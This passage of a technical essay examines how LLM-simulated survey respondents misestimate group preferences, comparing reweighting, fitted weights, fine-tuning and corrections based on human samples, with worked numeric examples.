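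Suppose 60 percent of a group prefers $x$. If every simulated member gives the group's most likely answer, the simulated share is 100 percent, and changing the group's weight can't correct it. Asking each simulated respondent for a probability could give 60 percent instead. In Prolific's experiment, asking for probabilities cut the error by 35 to 48 percent. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) couldn't remove the remaining error, as the algebra implies, because it pools and weights whatever answers it receives. The multilevel model had worked well in Kim's comparison because it was fitted to human answers.

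In Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly, each respondent makes a single forced choice, so it may have the same weakness. Asking for probabilities instead would be an easy change, but it can produce too much variation. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked for whole distributions, answers within each group varied more than the real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also found the models' probabilities too spread out, and sharpens them before drawing an answer.

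The best method depends on what the developer needs. In Prolific's test, one of the worst methods at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular one. That method might be acceptable for training a model on majority answers, but not for a target utility.

Repeating the simulation won't reveal these errors. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran the same survey on meat substitutes in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could come to match one another very closely without matching the human answers as well.

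### Matching totals without matching people

A simulation can also match a population's overall answers while getting individual people's answers wrong. According to *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), a good match for a whole population doesn't establish that individual answers or differences between groups are right. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated individuals' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they represented.

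Mismatches between simulated and real respondents matter even when a developer needs only totals, because errors that cancel under one set of weights may not cancel under another. Suppose a population has two equal groups. In reality, 90 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B prefer $x$, but the simulation reverses these figures. Both totals are 60 percent, so comparing the simulation with a national poll would reveal no error. If the developer then chooses a constituency in which group A has 70 percent of the weight, the real share rises to 72 percent and the simulated share falls to 48 percent.

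A check against one national total therefore can't show that a simulation is safe to reweight. The developer also needs to check the cells, where some of the apparent error will be noise. According to Rennard and Xypolopoulos, even a perfect simulation would typically be at a distance of about 0.15 from the answers of 20 real people who divide evenly among four options.

The relationships between answers can be wrong too. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares how strongly answers to 52 attitude questions are related in 28 models and in a US survey. If simulated people's opinions are too strongly or too weakly related, weighting by one opinion will shift the others by the wrong amount.

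### Where simulation does well

Some simulations come much closer to human answers. Suchecki and Florès describe a method from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive, in which the model answers in its own words and software converts the text to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced the ranking of the products about 90 percent as well as repeating the human survey would. It also kept a realistic spread of ratings. This result shows that simulated respondents don't always produce poor distributions, though toothpaste buyers may agree with each other more than voters do.

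Elections offer a test on events that the model can't have memorized. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 US Senate races in 2026, synthetic polls typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, presents the result as a defeat for simulation, although the synthetic polls' typical error was only 1.9 points larger. However, a state's past votes are strong evidence of how it will vote next, and a developer has no such record for most pairs of outcomes.

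More information about each person can make simulated respondents answer more like real people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built more than 1,000 simulations from two-hour interviews with real Americans. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), these simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic information reached about 70 percent.

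Park and Zou's team measured how well each simulation predicted its own person, while Prolific measured the distribution of all the answers. A method can get better at predicting individuals and still reproduce the overall distribution poorly, so this result doesn't contradict Prolific's finding that interviews failed to beat a single overall guess.

The interviews took about 2,000 hours of participants' time, and a developer who can recruit 1,000 people could ask them some of the questions directly. Interviews make more sense if the simulations will answer thousands of pairs that the participants could not. The participants were also volunteers from an online panel, recruited to fill demographic quotas, so a developer would still need weights to correct the sample's composition.

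### Weights fitted to human answers

Weights can reduce response error if a developer chooses them for that purpose, instead of matching population shares. *Prompts to Proxies*, a 2025 method by Bingchen Wang, Zi-Yu Khoo and Jingtan Wang, starts with a pool of simulated respondents and known human answers to a set of questions. It looks for the weights that make the simulated totals match the human ones. In simplified form, it chooses the weights $u_k$ that minimize

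$$\sum_q \Big(\sum_k u_k\,\hat p_{kq} - p_q\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |u_k|$$

where $p_q$ is the human vote share on question $q$ and $\hat p_{kq}$ is the probability that simulated respondent $k$ chooses the first option. The last term penalizes large weights and reduces many of them to zero, so the method keeps a small set of useful respondents.

These weights cancel errors on the questions used to fit them but can create errors on other questions. In the following invented example, Democrats and Republicans are each half of the population, and the developer fits the weights to question 1.

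| | Simulated Democrats | Simulated Republicans | Real total | Total with true weights | Total with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% | 40% | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| Question 2 | 30% | 80% | 55% | 55% | 65% |

Giving Democrats 30 percent of the weight makes the total on question 1 exactly right, but it introduces a 10-point error on question 2, where the simulation was already right. Fitting the weights to hundreds of questions makes this less likely, but it works only if the model's errors on new questions resemble its errors on the questions used for fitting.

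Wu and colleagues fitted the method to one set of questions, then tested it on 860 new ones in 19 countries. With three of the four models, it did better than a prompt that gave only the country. But Wu and colleagues' own method, which used no human answers, had a lower distance than the fitted method with all four models (0.279 compared with 0.290 on Qwen3-14B). Because they were testing a rival to their own method, an independent comparison would be useful.

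They also tested fine-tuning the simulator on human answers, a method Yong Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025. This was the best method by far with Mistral-7B, at 0.215, and the worst by far with Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.545. Human data can make a simulator much better, but a developer has to check the result on questions that weren't in the training set.

Fitted weights need human answers from every country they cover, so the test included only 19 countries instead of 131. Existing surveys can supply many of these answers cheaply, though few include comparisons such as a kayak versus a horse. Fitted weights also can't be read as population shares. Democrats might get 30 percent of the weight because simulated Democrats are too enthusiastic, not because real Democrats should count for 30 percent. A developer who publishes fitted weights should publish the intended population shares beside them,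 or readers may mistake a technical correction for a decision about how much each group should count.

### Correcting the answers directly

A developer can instead keep the population weights unchanged and correct the answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* compares the pooled simulated answers to a question with the distribution of human answers, then shifts each respondent's probabilities as little as possible along the answer scale until the pooled answers match. For a vote between two outcomes, this makes the simulated share equal the known human share.

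This correction requires a human result for every question. Once a developer has that result, the simulation adds nothing to the national estimate, though it could still help estimate the answers of smaller groups or a different constituency. Those estimates would depend on the simulated differences between groups, which the correction doesn't check.

The correction described earlier is less demanding because it needs a human sample of only a few hundred people. It can remove the response error from a total, apart from noise, even when the simulation is badly biased. When human answers are scarce, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) favors using most of them for this kind of correction rather than all of them for fine-tuning.

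A sample of real people directly corrects the simulation only on the questions those people answered. Suppose a developer tests 50 pairs of outcomes and finds that the simulation overstates support for the more left-wing outcome by 8 points on average, with errors on individual pairs typically varying by 10 points around that average. Subtracting 8 points from the untested pairs would reduce their typical error from 12.8 points to 10. This is worth doing, but most of the error would remain. The correction would work better if the developer could sort the pairs into topics with similar errors.

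Population weights become useful again at this stage, because real people have answered. Suppose the simulation overstates support for $x$ by 4 points among the young and 14 points among the old, and each group is half the population. The correct adjustment is to subtract 9 points. If 70 percent of the human sample is young, the unweighted average gap is 7 points, and subtracting it leaves the total 2 points too high. Weighting the human sample by age gives the correct 9-point adjustment.
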